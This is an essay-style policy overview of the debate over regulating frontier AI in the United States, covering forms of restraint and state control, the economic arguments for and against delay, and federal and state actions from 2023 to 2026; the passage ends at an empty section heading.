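# Whether frontier AI development needs regulatory restraint, and the risks of state and corporate control

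## What is being restrained, and who might control it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most capable models of its time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, analysing documents and answering scientific questions. The companies or public bodies that train frontier models are called frontier developers. Since 2023, governments, developers and researchers have argued about whether governments should restrict how these models are built and released, or delay such restrictions for a time. They have also argued about whether it would be more dangerous for governments or companies to control the models. Much of the debate takes place in the United States because the leading developers are based there.

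The definition compares a model with its rivals, so the models it covers change every few months. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls it a "moving relative benchmark". Lawmakers need a firmer definition. California's transparency law, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later adjustments, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A company can work out before training whether the law will apply to it. But the computation threshold does not change as the technology advances, and the state's Department of Technology must reconsider the definitions every year from 2027.

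President Donald Trump took a different approach in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer has to ask whether its model is covered. A model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would presumably fall outside the order.

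Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, lead at the start of December 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores public models on office work, coding, science and general knowledge in its Intelligence Index. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra trails only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon came third a day later, with 61 points. The order is unstable. In late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, Google's best model had 50 points and the leading model had 58.

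Conner also counts Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as frontier developers, along with the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The Chinese companies are best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader in October, and its weights had not yet been published. No government can recall a model once copies of its weights are circulating, which matters for several of the restraints below.

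Public rankings omit systems that companies keep private. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had an unreleased research system more capable than its newest product (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A rule that takes effect only at release would not cover such a system.

### Forms of restraint

From weakest to strongest, these are the main things a government can require of a frontier developer:

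1. No special rules. The company obeys the laws that bind every business. Minimal restraint is the policy of adding nothing specific to frontier AI, either for a set period or until someone shows harm.
2. Transparency rules. The company publishes its safety plans and test results and reports incidents, but nobody can stop the model.
3. Mandatory testing. The company lets a qualified outsider test the model or audit its precautions.
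4. Power to block a release. The company holds back or withdraws a model if the government finds the risk unacceptable.
5. Licensing. The company may not train or release a model until the government has given permission.
6. Pacing. The company keeps the growth of its models' capabilities below a chosen speed, while development continues.
7. A pause. The company stops developing more capable models until a date passes or some condition is met.

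SB 53 shows how much a transparency rule can require. A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments whenever it deploys a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must disclose how far any outside testers were involved, but it does not have to hire one.

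Legislators have disagreed most about whether to require outside evaluation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that Illinois requires it, while New York dropped the requirement from its own law after fierce opposition. The draft Great American AI Act in Congress would make developers hire auditors to judge whether their precautions are adequate, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* found nothing in the text that would make a company follow the auditor's advice. A more intrusive version would use embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's.

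The companies disagree about the fourth step. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal, in which the evaluator cannot block a deployment, with Anthropic's, in which the government can block or reverse one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes limiting that power to four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three.

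Under a blocking power, a company can release a model unless the government stops it, while under a licensing requirement it must wait for approval. In de facto licensing, companies need approval although no law requires it. Conner applies the term to American practice since June 2026. Trump's order of that month expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, but within weeks the government was deciding when particular models could reach the public.

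Pacing is the newest and least developed idea on the list. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Others do want something close to one. Improve the News' *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban* covers a 2025 appeal to prohibit work on AI that would far surpass human abilities.

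In a federal country, regulation can also tighten at the national level while loosening at the state level. This can happen through preemption, where a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same matter. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would give the federal government the power to block models and would also preempt state AI laws.

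### Forms of state control

State control is a government's power over what frontier models developers build, who may use them and for what. Corporate control is the same power in the hands of the companies. The state's version also comes in degrees:

1. Purchasing conditions. The company meets the government's terms or loses the sale.
2. Approval of releases. The company waits for officials to agree on when a model comes out and who gets it first.
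3. A share of ownership. The company answers to the government as one of its shareholders.
4. Nationalisation. The company passes into state ownership, or takes its orders from the state.
5. A single national project. The company hands its frontier work, with the staff and computing power behind it, to one state-directed programme.

Purchasing conditions are the mildest of these because a company can refuse them. In July 2025 the Trump administration barred federal agencies from buying AI "infused with partisan bias", CIO Dive reported, but a developer that disliked the rule could still sell to other customers. Refusing may have consequences, though. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department set out to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Conner describes the fight as legal and political.

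The order is approximate. A small stake without voting rights may give a government less control than the power to approve releases. Of the last two forms, nationalisation changes who owns the developers, while a single project changes how many there are. A government could nationalise three companies and leave them competing, or bring private companies into one project by contract without buying any of them.

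### The risks at issue

Four dangers come up throughout the debate.

- Misuse: someone uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon that would otherwise have been beyond them.
- Loss of control: AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them.
- Economic disruption: AI does so much paid work so cheaply that many people lose their jobs faster than new ones appear, or for good.
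- Concentration of power: whoever controls the most capable systems no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials, workers or voters, and so escapes their checks.

American frontier laws deal mainly with the first two. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, or a model evading control. The definition does not cover job losses. It also exempts "lawful activity of the federal government", so the law does not protect against abuses of power that the federal government has made legal. European rules are broader, and CSIS lists large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among the harms they cover.

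### Why the two disputes are separate, and where they meet

How strict the rules should be is one question, and whom to fear is another. People combine the answers in every possible way.

| | Sees the greater danger in companies | Sees the greater danger in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Wants binding rules | The senators negotiating the September 2026 draft: a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models | Adam Conner: safety law from Congress, with courts able to review any order against a model |
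| Wants few or no rules | Yann LeCun: strict rules would leave AI to a handful of large companies | David Sacks: let the companies compete, and beware of governments using AI to control people |

The senators' place in the table is an inference from what they would put into law. Conner's is based on an explicit position. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Amodei belongs nearby because he asks for a blocking power in his essay and also warns that a government could use AI to entrench itself through automated weapons and surveillance.

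In October 2023 LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of rival laboratories of lobbying for rules that would shut out open models. Meta had an interest in that argument because it was then publishing its own models' weights. Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI in 2025, spoke of winning a global competition. In a podcast interview that autumn, he said the danger to worry about was Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. Within a year, the administration he had advised was approving model releases one at a time.

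The disputes are connected because whoever enforces a restraint gains power by doing so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes three possible enforcers, each proposed by the head of a leading developer. Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the one that certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one for American stockbrokers. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. All three want outside testing of much the same models, but their proposals would put very different people in charge.

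Companies or government officials could misuse any of these bodies. Critics cited by Axios fear regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves, because the largest developers already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a certification process and start-ups do not. Conner worries about officials, pointing out that under a secret approval system, a president could let one party's national committee have a new model before an election and keep it from the other's.

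Some restraints give the government more power than others. A transparency rule gives officials reports, while a power to block releases gives them the final decision on a product. That same legal power can be described as either a safety measure or state control. Without any rules, companies decide what to build and whom to serve, and a government can still use laws written for other purposes, as the US government did with export controls in June 2026.

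### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- July 2025: Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
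- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump orders the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and restricts access to it.
- June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary pre-release access on the 2nd, and the Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on the 12th.
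- 28 July 2026: Employees of leading AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 14 September 2026: The press reports on the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

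## Arguments for a period of minimal restraint

The case for minimal restraint comes from a long tradition in American technology policy. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute in Washington, calls it "permissionless innovation": people try out new technologies without asking first, and the government responds to harms once they appear. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) summarises this view of AI policy as enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which legislators would add no rules specific to AI. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, leaves room for a little more. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he favours light rules aimed at core concerns, since anything heavier would have to survive a presidential veto.

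Five arguments support a period of minimal restraint, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest. The case depends largely on whether a bad rule is harder to undo than a bad model release.

### What officials can know in advance

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people. Many of these facts concern particular places and moments, and no central office could collect them before they went out of date. Opponents of early AI rules apply this argument to regulators. To write a good rule, an official has to know which uses of a model are dangerous, which precautions work and what they cost. Developers, customers and attackers each hold some of that knowledge, and some of it will not exist until people have tried the technology. An official who writes a rule without it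 may forbid something useful or require a precaution that does nothing. On this view, it is better to let people use the technology and to regulate once the facts are known.

The conclusion follows only if waiting produces the knowledge, the knowledge reaches the officials, and people can repair whatever goes wrong in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to doubt the last condition in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society could change it easily but does not know what needs changing. Once the harms are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Both sides of the AI debate use this Collingridge dilemma, though Thierer's side tends to stress the early ignorance and its opponents the later entrenchment. Collingridge himself advised preferring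 choices that people could still correct later.

Governments have a poor record of foresight. The legal researchers Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which Congress tried to regulate home taping. Personal computers made the act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has aged better.

But officials can also ask for knowledge they lack, so their ignorance is a poor reason not to require reports, even if it is a good reason not to prescribe detailed precautions. Hayek's answer to scattered knowledge was the price system, but prices don't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The developer may know from its own tests. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

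### What delay costs

A rule that slows AI down also postpones the good it would have done. If better models speed up the search for drugs, some patients will die because of the delay. Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Winter and Bullock think that regulation kept nuclear plants from competing on cost, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They add that a richer society with better AI might be better able to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, in which case delay could raise the risk of catastrophe.

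The trade-off has a simple form. Restraint pays if

Δp × L > D × B

where Δp is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss if it happens, D is the years of delay, and B is the benefit forgone in each of those years. Here are two sets of invented numbers. Neither is an estimate.

| | Case A (invented) | Case B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability of catastrophe (Δp) | 2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
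| Loss in a catastrophe (L) | $1,000 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| Expected loss avoided (Δp × L) | $20 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Delay (D) | 1 year | 2 years |
| Benefit forgone per year (B) | $5 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Cost of delay (D × B) | $5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Result | Restraint pays | Restraint does not pay |

The two cases make the same assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be and how useful AI is. They differ only in how well the restraint works and how long it takes.

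Counting lives instead of dollars makes a much smaller reduction in risk seem enough to justify a delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI medicine would save 2 million people a year and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion. A two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points. Anyone who takes extinction seriously will find that threshold low. Advocates of minimal restraint mostly reply that restrictions would not reduce the risk at all, or would increase it by giving China the lead.

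Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no record of similar events and no exact model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but legislators who decline to estimate Δp still have to vote, and those who vote against a restriction because of its cost are implicitly assuming that Δp is smaller than D × B / L.

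The length of the delay also depends on the rule. A pause or a slow licensing process could delay a model by years, whereas a company can publish its safety plan without holding up a model. The argument from delay is therefore much stronger against the strictest restraints than against transparency rules.

Extra time reduces the risk only if someone uses it for safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. In a scenario built on forecasters' judgments, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the developer does safety research first and follows the same development path later, the risk falls to 8%. Customers give up 13% of the value of five years' service, including all of the value from the first two years. The plan works only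 if safety research is productive enough, and Gan notes that nobody has measured its productivity. If it is low, the same reduction in risk could take years longer.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

A sum in dollars treats the trillionth dollar as just as useful as the first. The Stanford economist Charles Jones drops that assumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run a technology that makes everyone richer and might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Another year is worth the gamble as long as

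δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today: a year of life is worth around $250,000, and consumption is around $40,000 per person. As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose and less use for additional money. Eventually the gamble stops being worthwhile.

Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Jones describes the risk figures as "completely made up". Growth divided by risk is 10, above the threshold of 6, so the society starts using AI. When it stops depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. The society then runs AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of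 extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much people consume. The society then stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is only 5, and the society does not start using AI in either case.

In Jones's second version, the society takes the risk only once, and AI may also help people live longer. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the society should accept.

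| γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, greater wealth justifies little additional risk of extinction. Even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer lives justify far more risk, because a lower death rate and a chance of extinction are both measured in lives. So the argument from delay is strong if AI will cut death rates soon and fairly weak if it will mainly make people richer.

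Jones's model leaves out safety research, and he acknowledges that it may be best to wait while such research lowers the risk. The model treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree. It also doesn't settle whose tolerance for risk should count. In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones remarks that the entrepreneurs building AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

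### Irreversible damage

Jones's model assumes that society knows the odds from the start, while *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns them over time. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, and every year without one makes people more optimistic. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

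In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm. One example assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster shows itself, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back after adopting it. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. A technology that adds more to growth should therefore spread more slowly, contrary to the usual argument against delay. The possible damage grows with the technology's contribution to growth, and the long-run benefits are so large that a short delay reduces them very little.

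The result depends on irreversibility and on the size of the damage. If every sector could switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old. Where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

Advocates of minimal restraint can also fairly challenge the model's assumption that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors have switched. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* presents the work of Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, who thinks that people discover many harms only through real use. The harm from misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement of workers are all hard to assess in a laboratory. If Gans is right, society learns nothing about these harms by waiting, and should adopt AI sooner to find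 them sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may aid learning and leave the question to later work. Their own point about education is that schools may be unable to go back once chatbots are everywhere.

Gans's argument works for harms that arrive gradually and that people can correct, but not for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped control, where people might learn of the danger only through a catastrophe. Without government intervention, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because each bears only part of the damage it risks. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by letting low-risk sectors choose whether to adopt and holding back the most dangerous ones until a set date. Their model concerns where people use a technology, not who may build it, so it supports limits on dangerous uses more directly than limits on training.

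### Compliance costs and small firms

A safety team, an audit and a legal department cost a company with 50 employees nearly as much as one with 5,000, and the larger company can spread the cost over far more sales. Strict rules may therefore protect the large firms they were meant to restrain. In the Washington Examiner's *The age of AI is here* (2025), Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, argues that differing state laws have this effect, because a business has to be "pretty big" to adapt its product to every jurisdiction, and small ones drop out. Jamison wants a federal policy of not regulating AI at all.

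The best evidence on this comes from the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. Because the store is global, they had no unaffected apps for comparison, and other changes at Google may account for some of the exits.

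In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared European technology start-ups with American ones before and after the law took effect. Relative to the American firms, the weekly number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Their data covered only the first few months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

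Large firms gained market share under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, at least at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

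None of the three studies measures the value of the privacy that people gained, but they show that a broad rule can hurt small firms quickly. However, the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, even someone making an app at home, while SB 53's main duties apply only to large frontier developers. Writing a safety plan costs these developers a trivial amount compared with training a model, so it would be a mistake to expect a third of them to close.

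The investment result may carry over better, because investors in a young AI company hope it will grow large enough for the rules to apply. The danger is also greater with licensing than with reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licences would leave fewer companies making models, so a flaw in one model could spread to the many products built on it.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

A rule may be hard to repeal once it exists. An agency employs people to enforce it, companies that have paid to comply may not want newcomers to escape the expense, and legislators busy with other matters may not revisit it. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in the Washington Examiner, says that administrative regulation too often works like a "one-way ratchet", whereas judges can adjust the common law in either direction. If early rules are likely to be wrong and to stay in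 place, legislators should be slow to write any.

Old rules can also become too narrow rather than too strict. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock recount that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That would have left SB 1047 too narrow. The home-taping law likewise became more irrelevant than oppressive. Nuclear regulation is the better example of a rule that did lasting damage.

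Governments also reverse themselves more often than the ratchet metaphor implies. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software, and courts and the executive branch later loosened the restrictions. Legislators can make reversal easier with expiry dates, or by letting an agency update the definitions, as Winter and Bullock recommend. A lack of rules can also be hard to reverse, because companies that have built their business on unrestricted releases will fight to keep them. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

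### Whether existing law is enough

Fraud committed with a chatbot is still illegal, and people can already sue a company whose product injures them. Jamison compares AI with the early car, which made it easier to rob a bank and get away. The police changed their methods and the courts worked out who was liable for what, but governments did not regulate cars to prevent robberies. Ball thinks the courts could develop AI law in the same way, case by case as real injuries occur, and that it would be unwise to write many concerns into statute before anyone understands what AI requires.

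Governments did regulate cars for other reasons, however, licensing drivers and, in the 1966 act of Congress, authorising federal safety standards for vehicles. Lawsuits work well when a victim can show who caused the harm and the defendant can pay for it. An AI catastrophe might meet neither condition. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and a company cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns. Past that point, additional harm costs the company nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

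The law also has gaps in what it forbids. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock believe that a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in markets, but their historical examples also involve regulation. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies neglected safety as long as other people suffered the consequences, and regulation stopped them. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. Regulators intervened little in that industry, but they had the power to take a company off the road.

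### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Several of these arguments rest on a belief that society will have time to see problems coming. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest explanation of why it might. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and adopting those products. Factories had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because the gains came only when owners redesigned the whole factory around it.

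Safety concerns slow adoption further. One widely used program for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it used antibiotics that a doctor had already prescribed as a sign of sepsis. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve very quickly.

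They oppose licensing and limits on open-weight models, but support transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, and they do not advocate minimal restraint, though people often cite them as if they did. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, adds that the argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

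Events in 2026 have supported part of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis and weakened another part. AI methods have advanced quickly. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that the length of task AI agents can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Ordinary workplaces have changed much more slowly, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 16% of American employees used AI daily at work in the third quarter.

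One of Narayanan and Kapoor's specific forecasts has fared worse. They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity is a weak test, since people often do it willingly, so the result does not refute their forecast, but it does make it look much less safe.

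The larger problem is that slow adoption protects society only from harms that come through adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. Slow adoption can favour the attacker, because it delays better defences at the hospitals, schools and power companies that need them. Narayanan and Kapoor propose investing in those defences, and they think restrictions on models would gain a few months at most before open-weight models caught up.

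AI companies are also quick to adopt their own products. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some of these companies report that current models write most of the code for the next ones. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a paper by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict limits. Legislators probably do have years to respond to changes in ordinary office work, but they have much less time to respond to cyberattacks or to AI research that speeds itself up.

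### Few rules now, more capacity to act

Winter and Bullock accept much of the case for waiting. They distrust detailed rules written in ignorance and would impose few of them for now. But they do not think government can stay out permanently. Nobody wants private citizens to be able to buy nuclear weapons, and if AI comes to matter as much to national security, the government will step in whether or not it is prepared. If it is unprepared, its intervention is likely to be clumsy and harsh. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so the work has to begin before anyone can prove that it is necessary. They call this strategy "radical optionality".

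Winter and Bullock's first priority is information. Companies would publish their safety plans and report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency, and auditors would later check whether the plans were adequate and whether the companies followed them. The law would protect employees who warned the government of a serious danger, even if their employer had done nothing illegal. Winter and Bullock also favour "if-then" rules, which legislators write in advance but take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test.

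Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because it would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify the money. This resembles an argument for bans that they reject, which is that a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. The reasoning is more defensible for spending, since a country can recover from wasted money more easily than from a catastrophe or a lost technology.

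The proposal would require a great deal from the state. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want similar investments in defence, say that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have weakened the American government's ability to carry them out. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. Officials would also have to recognise when to act, and have the legal power to do so, while the models kept improving. If Congress holds off on rules and never builds the capacity to act, the result would be ordinary minimal restraint.

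## What happened under minimal federal restraint in the United States, 2025 to mid-2026

From January 2025 until the spring of 2026, the US federal government followed a policy close to minimal restraint. It repealed the few federal requirements on frontier developers, added none, and tried to stop the states from adding their own. This period is the closest thing to a test of the policy, but it is an imperfect test because it lasted about 16 months, states passed their own laws during it, and the repealed federal rules were already weak.

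### What the federal government repealed

President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Until the government wrote testing guidelines, they also had to report any tests of whether the model made it easier to acquire biological weapons or to find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations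 and computing power.

None of this let officials stop a company from releasing a model, even if the company had reported an alarming test result. When Biden left office, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finalized it.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. It also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

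Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments at a summit in Paris that February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said (quoted in Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). His subject was AI opportunity, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, AGORA's copy) followed in July and called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It directed agencies to look for federal rules that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. But the plan also gave the government work to do on safety. It directed the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and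 federal agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

On paper, the White House's AI Action Plan was fairly close to the mix of few rules and growing capacity that Winter and Bullock would recommend a year later. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed the section on testing but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

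### Two attempts to stop the states

In June 2025 Republican senators tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate version, states that kept enforcing AI laws would risk losing federal broadband funding, though the amount was disputed. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes an early text that applied to $500 million of new funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, said later wording put $42 billion at risk.

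Microsoft, Meta and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios wanted the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). An unusual coalition opposed it. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

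Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, Inside Privacy reports. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because by then the moratorium was bound to fail and even Cruz voted to remove it.

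The administration tried again in December, this time without Congress. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) relied on lawsuits and funding, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and the states responsible would lose access to part of their broadband money. It also called for a draft federal law to override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

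California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

### What the states did anyway

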